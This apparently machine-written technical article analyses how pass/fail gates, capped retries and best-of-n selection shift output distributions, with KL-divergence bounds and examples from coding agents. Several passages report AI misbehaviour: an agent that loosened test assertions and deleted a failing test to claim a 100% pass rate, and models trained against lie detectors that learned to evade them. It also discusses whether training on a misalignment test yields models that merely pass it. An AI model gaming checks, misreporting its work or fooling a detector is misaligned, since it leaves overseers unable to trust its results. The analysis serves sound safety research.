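# How much optimisation pass-fail gates exert when outputs are resampled or retried

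## Gates, retries and how selection is measured

A coding agent is a language model that can read a software project, edit its files and run commands. Developers often give one a bug report and a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, and let it produce patches until one passes every test. The tests filter out failing patches, but because the agent replaces each failed patch with a new one, they also determine which patch the developer receives. In that sense they optimise the output. How hard they optimise depends mostly on how often patches fail and on what the agent learns from a failure.

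Commercial tools now offer this loop as a built-in command. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), by Delba de Oliveira and Michael Segner, describes one for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The user sets a goal, such as passing a certain number of tests. Whenever the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the goal has been met and, if not, sends the agent back to work. The loop ends when the goal is met or the agent reaches the user's turn limit. Anthropic recommends the command for jobs like moving a module to a new API, where the agent can work until all the calling code compiles and the tests pass.

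If the fifth patch passes, the tests have selected it only for passing those tests on that machine. A patch that repairs the bug will usually pass, but so will one that returns the expected value for the one input tested and is wrong everywhere else. Researchers in automated program repair call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests and "correct" only if it meets the requirement behind them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction from early repair systems to today's agents. The loop stops at the first plausible patch, so whether that patch is correct depends on which plausible patches the agent tends to write.

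### What a gate checks and what it misses

A *gate* is a check that returns only pass or fail and determines whether an output is released or a candidate remains under consideration. An *attempt* is one candidate that the generator produces and submits. The *base distribution* is the distribution of the generator's outputs before any selection; for the coding agent, it is the distribution of patches from thousands of fresh runs on the same bug. The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one draw from the base distribution passes the gate.

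A *false pass* is an output that passes but lacks the quality the gate is meant to check. The *false-pass rate* is the probability that an output lacking the quality passes, and it is easily confused with the share of passes that are false. Suppose 10 of 100 patches from the base distribution are correct, and a gate passes all 10 along with 9 of the 90 wrong ones. The pass rate is 19%, and the false-pass rate is 9 in 90, or 10%. But 9 of the 19 passing patches are wrong, so 47% of passes are false. That share is high even though the gate rejects 90% of wrong patches, because wrong patches are nine times as common as correct ones in the base distribution.

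Shares of that size occur in practice. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with tests attached. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged). Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, which makes them false passes only if the gate is meant to certify that code is fit to merge, not just that it fixes the issue.

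Nobody can directly observe whether a whole program is correct, so researchers usually rely on a second, stricter check that they hide from the agent. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of coding agents and scored the patch at each step with hidden tests. The agents saw only the results of the tests they ran themselves. Researchers can then count false passes, but only those that the hidden tests catch. This approach is central to the audit by Wu and colleagues, which separates checks that were visible during the search from evidence that evaluators held back until it had finished.

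The definitions also assume that the gate stays fixed while the agent works, which is not always true. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, a case study published in 2026, followed an agent that had permission to edit tests because its job was to repair failing ones. In one suite it replaced a check that a value equals 5 with a check that accepts almost any non-zero value. In another it removed a test case it could not fix, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate. Wu and colleagues cite an older example, in which the test set-up for the PHP language let the patched interpreter take part in judging its own tests. In such cases the original gate's pass rate no longer describes the run, so the measures of selection below apply only where the agent cannot rewrite the check.

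A gate is one way of using a *proxy score*, which a machine can measure easily, in place of the *true quality* that people care about. OpenAI, for example, trains reward models, networks that predict which answers people will prefer, because careful human judgement of every answer is too slow. A gate's proxy score has only two values, pass and fail. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard warning about relying on proxies. The entry *Goodhart's Law* in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship gives Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

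The law is too strong if taken literally. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a scorer which overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so choosing the top-scoring one does no harm. The harm comes from errors that favour some outputs over others, and it grows as the procedure relies more heavily on the score, though the law does not specify how quickly.

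### Checking once and replacing failures

The agent from the earlier example, whose patches are 10% correct and 90% wrong, now has a hundred bugs to fix, each with that same mix. In the simplest policy, the agent writes one patch per bug, the gate checks it, and a failed patch leaves the bug open. The developer receives 19 patches, 9 of them wrong, and 81 bugs remain. The gate puts no pressure on the agent, because its verdicts don't affect what the agent writes. No kind of patch is more likely to reach the developer than the agent was to write it, because for each patch the gate either leaves that probability unchanged or cuts it to zero.

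If the agent instead retries each bug until a patch passes, with the same generator and gate, the developer receives a hundred patches, of which about 53 are correct and 47 wrong. Retrying moves the probability that was on failing patches to passing ones, both correct and wrong. Without retries, wrong patches reached the developer for 9 of the hundred bugs.

The share of wrong patches among those released is 47% under both policies, so the released patches alone can't show which policy was used. The policies differ in what happens to the slots that failures leave empty. A check can therefore turn from a filter into an optimiser, with no change to the check itself, if a script or a developer upstream starts refilling those slots. In METR's study each model had a single attempt at submitting a solution, so the false passes that the maintainers found reflect the models and the tests, without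 retries against those tests to increase their number.

Failures can make way for new candidates in several ways, and three procedures cover most of the practice.

*Retrying until a pass* means sampling repeatedly and independently from the base distribution and releasing the first output that passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) study this procedure in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, with unit tests as the gate. Real systems usually cap the number of tries. For example, De Oliveira and Segner's sample goal for Claude Code includes an instruction to stop after five.

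*Best-of-n* means drawing n samples, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. Stroebl and colleagues class this as ranking rather than gating, because whether a candidate is kept depends on the other candidates, whereas a gate accepts or rejects each one on its own. The two are nearly the same when the score is only pass or fail. Best-of-n then returns a passing output whenever the n samples contain one, much as retrying up to n times would. But if all n samples fail, best-of-n still returns one of them, while a gate would release nothing.

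In an *adaptive search*, later candidates depend on earlier verdicts. For example, a programmer reads the error message from a failing test and changes the offending line, or a machine-learning engineer picks the next training idea based on how earlier ideas scored on held-back data. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, contrasts adaptive search with drawing ideas at random until one meets a threshold. An adaptive search has no fixed pass rate, because the fifth candidate comes from a different distribution than the first.

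The coding agent at the start is retrying if it writes each patch in a fresh session with no trace of the earlier failures, and searching adaptively if it sees which tests failed and why. Claude Code's goal command searches adaptively, because it keeps the same session running from one turn to the next. Most coding agents probably search adaptively too, so mathematics that assumes independent draws may not apply to them.

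### Average shift and worst-case growth

To measure what selection has done, one compares two distributions: the base distribution, P, and the distribution of outputs after selection, Q. The usual yardstick is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / P(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. For each output one takes the ratio of its new probability to its old one, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighting each output by how often it appears after selection. The divergence is zero if selection changed nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

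Suppose an agent writes a short patch 25% of the time and a long one 75% of the time, and selection for short patches changes the split to 50–50. The short patches contribute 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.25), or 0.347, and the long ones contribute 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.75), or −0.203. The divergence is the sum, 0.144 nats. In base 2, it is 0.500 − 0.292 = 0.208 bits.

OpenAI uses the KL divergence to measure how much optimisation a procedure has applied. For retrying, it depends only on the pass rate, and for best-of-n it grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a similar measure for a single outcome in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If one random draw in 1,024 would match or beat the outcome, the outcome represents 10 bits of optimisation.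 One reader objected that this leaves out the number of trials, but that number measures effort, and is not enough to tell how far the output has moved.

The KL divergence is an average, so it limits how far other averages can move. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, selection can change its mean by at most the square root of half the divergence in nats. Wahi applies this standard inequality to the errors of a scorer. In the example with short and long patches, the limit is 0.27, and the share of short patches rose by 0.25.

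A rare outcome can become much more common even when the divergence is small. Suppose one patch in 10,000 from the base distribution deletes user data, and selection raises this to one in 100, perhaps because such patches happen to do well on the tests. The divergence is only 0.036 nats, a quarter of the figure for the short patches, because 99% of the output is much the same as before. The inequality for averages is too loose to help here, since it would allow the probability of deletion to rise by 13 percentage points from 0.01%.

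The *amplification factor* measures this second kind of change. It is the largest value of Q(y)/P(y), the ratio by which selection raises the probability of a kind of output y. It is 2 for the short patches and 100 for the ones that delete data. The same ratio matters in rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) explains that rejection sampling reproduces its target exactly if its threshold is at least as large as this ratio for every output.

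The factor is useful because it limits expected harm even when nobody knows which outputs are harmful. If no output becomes more than 100 times as likely, expected harm can grow at most 100-fold, however it is measured, provided the measure is never negative. Jessica Taylor used this reasoning to design "quantilizers", agents that choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) shows that choosing from the top 10% of actions raises expected harm at most 10-fold, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100-fold. This limit is reassuring if the base distribution almost never produces terrible actions, but much less so if it produces them fairly often.

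The KL divergence is therefore the better measure of whether typical patches have drifted, and the amplification factor is the better measure of the risk of a rare disaster. An average of logarithms cannot exceed the largest of them, so the divergence is never more than the logarithm of the amplification factor. The factor can still be enormous when the divergence is small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) warn against using divergence to rank optimisation methods, because different methods consume it so differently. They add that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

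Neither the divergence nor the amplification factor accounts for where the gate's mistakes are. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where a scorer wrongly gives the second one full marks. Shifting probability towards the first output, for a 70–15–15 split, produces a divergence of 0.280 nats and more than halves the chance of getting the overrated output. A much smaller shift, of 0.013 nats, raises that chance from 33% to 40%. The amplification factors, 2.1 and 1.2, are misleading in the same way, because the larger one belongs to the shift that makes the overrated output less likely. Both measures give an upper bound on the damage that selection can do, and how close a real gate comes to that bound depends on what it passes by mistake.

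## Retrying until an output passes

Suppose the coding agent writes each patch in a fresh session, and keeps writing until one passes. The developer receives a particular passing patch, y, on the first attempt with probability P(y). For y to arrive on the second attempt, the first patch must fail, which happens with probability 1 − p, and the agent must then write y, so the probability is (1 − p)P(y). For the third attempt it is (1 − p)²P(y), and so on. Adding up all the attempts gives

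Q(y) = P(y) · [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = P(y)/p.

Retrying until a patch passes samples from the base distribution conditioned on passing. Failing patches never reach the developer, and each passing patch becomes more likely by a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability that a single attempt passes. A passing patch that was twice as common as another therefore stays twice as common.

Retrying makes no output more than 1/p times as likely, so the amplification factor is 1/p. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability changes. That factor is 1/p for every patch the developer can receive, so the divergence is ln(1/p), or −ln p. OpenAI gives this formula for taking the first sample that lands in a chosen subset. The mean number of attempts is also 1/p, which *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives from the geometric distribution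 of the number of attempts.

| Pass rate | Mean attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of a pass | Largest rise in any output's probability | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 2-fold | 0.69 nats |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 10-fold | 2.3 nats |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 100-fold | 4.6 nats |

The coding agent's gate, with a pass rate of 19%, exerts 1.66 nats and takes 5.3 attempts on average.

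The 1/p limit covers kinds of output as well as single outputs. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses a limit of this type to bound how often a model reproduces a copyrighted work, by comparing the model with a "safe" one that never saw the work in training. If no single output is more than ten times as likely under the first model as under the safe one, then no group of outputs is either, because a group's probability is the sum of its outputs' probabilities. In the earlier example, selection made patches that delete user data a hundred times as common. Retrying could do that only if the gate passed 1% of patches or fewer, and at exactly 1% every data-deleting patch would have to pass.

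When attempts are independent, a patch that passes on the fortieth try has been selected no more heavily than one that passes on the first, because both come from the same distribution. With a pass rate of 10%, about one run in 60 needs forty attempts or more by chance. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) relies on the same fact in a proof about capped retries, where each round, once reached, has the same output distribution. The optimisation pressure depends on how strict the gate is, which a developer can estimate from logs by dividing total passes by total attempts.

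A second gate adds pressure only to the extent that it rejects outputs the first one passes. If a style checker rejects half of the patches that pass the tests, the combined pass rate halves and the divergence rises by 0.69 nats. If it rejects only patches that fail the tests, it adds no pressure, however many it rejects.

The formula is exact only for a gate that always gives the same output the same result. For a noisy gate, such as a flaky test suite that passes or fails the same code partly at random, −ln p and 1/p are upper limits. In the extreme case, a gate that passes every output with a probability of 50% takes two attempts on average but doesn't change the output distribution. Suppose instead that a gate passes every short patch and passes each long one with a probability of one in three. If 25% of patches are short, the pass rate is again 50%, and the released patches split evenly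 between short and long. This is the same 25-to-50% shift as in the previous section, with a divergence of 0.144 nats instead of 0.69. Short patches still double in frequency, so the amplification factor reaches its full value of 1/p.

### Capping the number of attempts

Most real systems stop after some number of failures, n, and some then release a failed output. DSPy's *Output Refinement*, a documentation page for a library that builds programs out of language-model calls, describes a function named BestOfN that returns the first answer to reach a threshold. If none does within the allowed tries, it returns the highest-scoring failure. One sample program asks for the capital of Belgium, allows three tries and accepts only one-word answers. If all three answers are longer, the user gets one of them, and nothing in it shows that it failed the check.

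The arithmetic is simplest if the system releases the last failure. The series for a passing output then stops after n terms, and its probability rises by the factor

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p.

The numerator is at most 1, so the factor can't exceed 1/p. It also can't exceed n, because it is the sum of n terms that are each at most 1. Failing outputs become less common, with their probability multiplied by (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

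A cap of five therefore affects strict gates much more than lenient ones. With a pass rate of 50%, the factor is 1.94 instead of 2, and only 3% of released outputs are failures. With a pass rate of 1%, the factor drops from 100 to 4.9 and the divergence from 4.6 nats to 0.04. But 95% of released outputs have then failed the check, so the cap removes the pressure mostly by letting failures through.

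Releasing the best-scoring failure when all n draws fail, as DSPy does, adds some selection among the failures, but retrying still multiplies any output's probability by at most n. An output can be released only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw.

A retry procedure can also release nothing when its attempts run out. Kalai and colleagues do this in a procedure that combines several models, some of which may be unsafe. Each round draws a candidate from one of the models and accepts it with a probability that is higher if the other models were also likely to produce it. The procedure abstains after R rounds without an acceptance, which happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ if each round has acceptance probability Z. Raising R makes abstention less likely but doesn't change the distribution of the answers the procedure does give.

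The example of the coding agent with a hundred bugs to fix shows how the policies compare. As before, 10% of its patches are correct, and the gate passes every correct patch and a tenth of the wrong ones.

| Policy | Patches released | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check once, release nothing on failure | 19 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| Up to five attempts, then release nothing | 65 | 34 | 31 | 47% |
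| Up to five attempts, then release the last failure | 100 | 34 | 66 | 66% |
| Retry without limit | 100 | 53 | 47 | 47% |

A developer deciding whether to trust a released patch needs to know what share of released patches are wrong. Capping the number of attempts doesn't change that share, as long as the system never releases a patch that failed. Someone responsible for the damage wrong patches do across all hundred bugs needs to know how many wrong patches the system releases per request, and that number rises with each extra attempt.

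Guarantees for systems that abstain usually limit the chance of a bad output per request. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest models in the group, with the user choosing how many models to average over. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a similar result for chatbots that should keep to one subject, such as health advice. Their method accepts a candidate answer only if its probability under the chatbot's model is not too far above its probability under a small model trained only on that subject. It tries up to T times and returns "Abstained" if no candidate is accepted. The bound on the probability of any particular off-topic answer is proportional to T, so allowing ten tries instead of one makes the guarantee ten times weaker. That can matter at scale.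 Emde and colleagues imagine an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, which requires the probability of a forbidden answer to be around one in a billion per request.

Fewer attempts mean more abstentions, however. Kalai and colleagues tried their procedure on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit-card number in its pictures. The procedure abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, on 10% with three and on none with four. It never released a picture with a hidden number, although with only 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. How bad it is to abstain depends on the use. In experiments on mathematics problems, Dorner and colleagues stopped after 25 tries and counted an empty result as a wrong answer. That is sensible for a benchmark, but for the health chatbot, abstaining would not be as bad as giving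 a wrong answer.

### What a pass is worth after retries

Matt MacDermott, in the 2025 post on misalignment detectors mentioned earlier, applies the same mathematics to whole AI models. Developers train each candidate model using an idea picked at random from a list. The gate is a test for misalignment, meaning aims the developers did not intend. Only 10% of the ideas produce an aligned model. The test is right 90% of the time, so it passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

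If the developers discard every model that fails and train another from a fresh idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the base rate. This is because 9% of all candidates are aligned and pass (0.1 × 0.9), and another 9% are misaligned and pass (0.9 × 0.1). The chance stays at 50% however many models fail first.

Suppose the developers instead penalise failing the test during training. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably make the small change needed to pass the test and leave the model's aims alone, so the chance of alignment would stay near 10%. Similarly, stopping strangers in the street until one can translate a French sentence finds someone who speaks French, while putting up a poster that offers a prize for translating that same sentence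 finds whoever looked up the answer.

This argument is strong because it requires so little of the test. The test can be easy to fool, as long as nothing in the process of producing candidates pushes them towards fooling it. Its error rates then stay the same as when the developers measured them, and a pass is as good evidence after six candidates as after one.

Retrying is still optimisation here. The pass rate is 18%, so the developers train 5.6 models on average, and the gate exerts 1.7 nats of pressure. Models that are misaligned but pass the test make up 9% of the candidates and 50% of the models they deploy. If they had tested only one model and deployed it only if it passed, they would have had a 9% chance of deploying a misaligned model and an 82% chance of deploying nothing. Retrying is far better than deploying the first model untested, which would be misaligned 90% of the time,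 but far worse than stopping at the first failure if a misaligned model would be a disaster.

Retrying optimises outputs without changing what a pass means. It raises the probability of every passing candidate by the same factor, so it changes what the developers deploy but not the proportion of passing candidates that are good.

The claim about training is less certain than the claim about retrying. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found something close to what MacDermott predicts. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of ethical dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. But *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found both honesty and evasion when it trained language models using a lie detector and varied the strength of a KL penalty, which keeps a model close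 to its starting point. When the detector caught about 70% of lies and the penalty was weak, around 90% of the responses were lies that the detector missed. With a stronger penalty, deception fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the models were mostly honest and the penalty mattered much less.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that training on a gate must be worse than retrying. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing and penalises it for diverging from the base distribution. They prove that as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the best possible policy approaches the base distribution conditioned on passing, which is what retrying produces. Every passing output earns the same reward, so only the penalty distinguishes between them, and it is lowest when they keep their original proportions. The theorem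 is about one model's answers rather than a list of training ideas, and real training may not reach the optimum. Still, it suggests that the damage in MacDermott's example comes from training through small changes to a model that is already misaligned, and not from the aim of passing.

MacDermott also gives a case in which retrying achieves very little. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The pressure can vary widely in this case, because the KL divergence measures how much a gate rejects, not how well it distinguishes between candidates. If the test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, it exerts 0.79 nats. If it passes 20% and 10%, it exerts 2.3 nats and the developers train more than four times as many models, but the chance that a passing model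 is aligned is still about 2%.

A reply published the same year objected to comparing the two strategies by the quality of the test alone. Bayes' rule applies to both:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models).

In the main example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test and the ratio is 9, so a pass gives even odds. Training on the test may push the ratio down towards 1, but it may also change the odds before the test. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and left the test useless, the developers would have a 60% chance of an aligned model, compared with 50% from retrying. If it raised the share only to 20%, holding the test back would have been better. The reply adds that training runs are expensive. Developers who can afford only two have a 33% chance of seeing a pass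 in MacDermott's example, so a higher pass rate may matter more to them than a trustworthy test.

The reply is right that the base rate and the quality of the test have to be judged together, but this doesn't affect the result about retrying, which takes both as given. Neither post measured how much a particular kind of training would change each of them, so that question remains open.

### Assumptions behind the result

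The −ln p result assumes a fixed generator, independent attempts, and no feedback between attempts. A developer who rewrites the prompt or switches models after three failures changes the base distribution, and therefore p.

Retries may not be independent attempts. Software that calls language models often stores responses and reuses them when a request is repeated, so a naive retry would submit the same failed answer. DSPy's function avoids this by giving each call a different identifier. Independence also fails when some tasks are harder than others or when all the candidates share a weakness, as training ideas from one research community might. In those cases, a pass on the fortieth attempt is less trustworthy than a pass on the first. Retries also commonly use feedback from earlier failures. DSPy has a second function, Refine, that writes a critique of each failed answer and passes it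 on as a hint for the next try.

The limit of n on a capped loop holds under weaker assumptions than the limit of 1/p. It requires only that each attempt, taken by itself, follows the base distribution, so it holds even if the attempts are strongly correlated. Neither limit holds for an agent that reads the results of its failed tests.

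## Picking the best of n and the log-n bound

Unlike retrying, best-of-n fixes the number of attempts and lets the standard vary. For example, the coding agent writes 64 patches for one bug, a reward model scores them, and the developer receives the patch with the highest score. There is no pass rate p, so the −ln p formula for retrying doesn't apply directly. The KL divergence from the base distribution is about one nat less than ln 64 (4.16 nats), the value it would have if the winner were simply drawn from the top 1/64 of that distribution.

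### Deriving the expression

We assume for now that no two patches have the same score and that no single patch is likely enough to turn up twice. We can then replace each patch's score with its rank u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores lower. A patch with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the patches the agent writes. Best-of-n only compares scores, so it picks the same patch if we use ranks instead. The rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, because 10% of patches are in the top 10%, 20% in the top 20%, and so on.

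The highest of n independent ranks is below u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's density at rank u, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The base distribution has density 1 at every rank, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio by which selection changes the probability of a patch at rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio after selection:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du.

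Integration by parts shows that the last integral equals −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence of best-of-n | Pass rate that gives retrying the same divergence | Mean attempts when retrying at that pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 53% | 1.9 |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 4.2% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.27% | 368 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 0.0045% | about 22,000 |

Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats. OpenAI cites the last row as a reason to use best-of-n only for small amounts of optimisation, because its reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

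A gate that passes only the top 1/n of outputs takes n attempts on average, the same number as best-of-n, but it exerts ln n nats of optimisation, which is nearly one nat more. With n = 64, the gate exerts 4.16 nats and best-of-n exerts 3.17. The gate exerts more because sampling continues until an output falls in the top 1/64, whereas best-of-64 stops after 64 draws, and in 36% of runs none of them is in the top 1/64.

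*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with retrying by win rate, the chance that the selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base distribution. The win rate is at most n/(n + 1) for best-of-n and 1 − p/2 for retrying, where p is the gate's pass rate. With 64 attempts on average, retrying wins 99.2% of the time, while best-of-64 wins 98.5%. Loosening the gate until it exerts 3.17 nats, the same as best-of-64, lowers retrying's win rate to 97.9%, but retrying then needs only 24 attempts on average, and best-of-24 wins just 96% of the time. Retrying therefore wins more often for the same average number of attempts, but less often for the same number of nats.

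### An upper bound, not an equality

For years researchers used the expression as if it were exact. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it to calculate the divergence of its best-of-n summaries. OpenAI called it exact for distributions without point masses, in which no single output has a probability above zero. Language models don't satisfy that condition, because every text they can write has a positive probability.

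Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is an upper bound. For every prompt and every n,

KL(best-of-n ‖ base) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n,

provided that there are finitely many possible outputs and no ties in score. More recent work, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), cites it as an inequality.

The derivation above overcounts because it treats every rank as a separate output. Suppose one patch makes up 10% of the base distribution and occupies the ranks from 0.8 to 0.9. Best-of-n returns it with probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. The integral also counts a shift in probability from the bottom of that range towards the top, but every rank in the range is the same patch, so this shift doesn't affect the output distribution. Each output contributes a non-negative error of this kind.

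The error is small when repeats are rare. If no output has a probability above δ, the gap between the expression and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million, the gap is at most 0.008 nats for best-of-64 and at most 2.0 nats, a third of the expression's value, for best-of-1,000. Beirami and colleagues also give a tighter version, which replaces δ with the probability that two draws are identical. The limit is then four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n samples, which a developer can estimate by counting duplicates.

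At the other extreme, Beirami and colleagues consider a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a score that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 4, the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the expression gives 0.64. The expression grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most double the probability of a 1.

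The same thing happens whenever the top-scoring output has a sizeable probability, because more samples hardly change the result once n is well above one over that probability. The divergence can also level off and then rise again. In another of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five possible outputs has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n almost always returns the second-best output, so the true divergence is about 1.4 nats, while the expression gives 3.6. The divergence rises again when n nears 10,000 and the best output starts to appear.

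Real prompts can resemble the coin. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 model for the capital of France, the expression was already loose at n of about 20, because the model gives so few different answers. An open-ended request for a patch is probably closer to the case where outputs rarely repeat, though it would be closer to the coin if the agent kept proposing the same fix.

### When the score is only pass or fail

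A gate's score has two values, so nearly every comparison is a tie. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it has the same output distribution as retrying up to n times and then releasing the last failure. Averaging the logarithms of the factors that the last section gave for that policy, (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p for passing outputs and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ for failing ones, gives

KL = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) · ln[(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p] + (1 − p)ⁿ · (n − 1) · ln(1 − p).

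As n grows, (1 − p)ⁿ goes to zero and the divergence approaches −ln p, its value when retries are unlimited. In the coin example, p = 0.5.

| n | KL divergence with a 19% pass rate | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.35 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 20 | 1.56 nats | 2.05 nats |
| 64 | 1.66 nats | 3.17 nats |
| 1,000 | 1.66 nats | 5.91 nats |

Going from 64 samples to 1,000 therefore adds almost no optimisation pressure from the coding agent's tests. A finer score, such as a reward model's, would still add some, because it also ranks the patches that pass.

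Beirami and colleagues' proof assumes there are no ties. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to scores with ties, provided selection changes how often each score occurs but not the relative frequencies of outputs with the same score. Random tie-breaking meets this condition, but a rule that prefers the shortest passing patch doesn't, because it makes length part of the score. The divergence can then exceed −ln p.

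Any procedure whose outputs always pass must also exert at least −ln p of optimisation. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, of all distributions whose outputs always pass, the base distribution conditioned on passing has the smallest KL divergence from the base distribution. In one of Dymetman's examples, five outputs have probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and the first three pass. Retrying until one passes keeps those three in proportion, at 20%, 44% and 36%, with a divergence of 0.69 nats. A model that always gives the first output passes just as reliably but has a divergence of 2.30 nats. Reinforcement learning that rewards only passing rewards both equally, so −ln p is a minimum for a trained model's divergence, not an estimate of it.

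In "soft" best-of-n, the system picks one of the n samples at random, with weights proportional to e^(β × score), so a larger β favours high scores more strongly. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores lie between 0 and R, the divergence is at most ln[n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−βR))]. This bound levels off at βR as n grows, but it does not depend on how common the high-scoring outputs are. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, account for this by proving that the divergence for any n is at most its limit as n goes to infinity. In calculations with eight possible outputs, that limit stayed fairly small if the base distribution already favoured the high-scoring outputs and was much larger if those outputs were rare.

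Phan and colleagues also estimate an upper bound from the weights alone, as ln n minus the entropy of the weights, averaged over many batches. On average, this estimate exceeds the limit by at most 0.69 nats. For plain retrying, Beirami and colleagues give a simpler method, which scores a run that passes on attempt M as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M is 1. The mean score over many runs is −ln p. A pass on the fifth attempt scores 2.08, but only the mean is informative.

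### The most that any output can gain

The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ is largest at the top rank, where it equals n. Best-of-n therefore makes no output or kind of output more than n times as likely. This is the same limit derived in the last section for a capped retry.

Earlier, selection raised the share of patches that delete user data from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Best-of-64 can't raise it that much. Even if the reward model scores these patches above all others, one can be selected only if it appears among the 64 samples, which happens in 0.64% of runs. Reaching 1% takes at least 101 samples.

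The limit holds for any rule that picks one of n draws. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) study such rules in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*. They find that reproducing a distribution in which some outputs are M times as likely as before takes on the order of M draws. They also find that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a few draws are enough, because the number needed to come within a given error of the target can grow exponentially with the divergence divided by that error.

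Few outputs gain anything like n-fold. With n = 64, only those in the top 6.4% become more likely at all, and everything below becomes rarer. Mroueh gives bounds on several other measures of distance, which fill in the picture between the average and the worst case:

| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| Total variation, the most that any group of outputs can gain or lose | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 |
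| Chi-squared divergence | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 1.29 | 31.3 |

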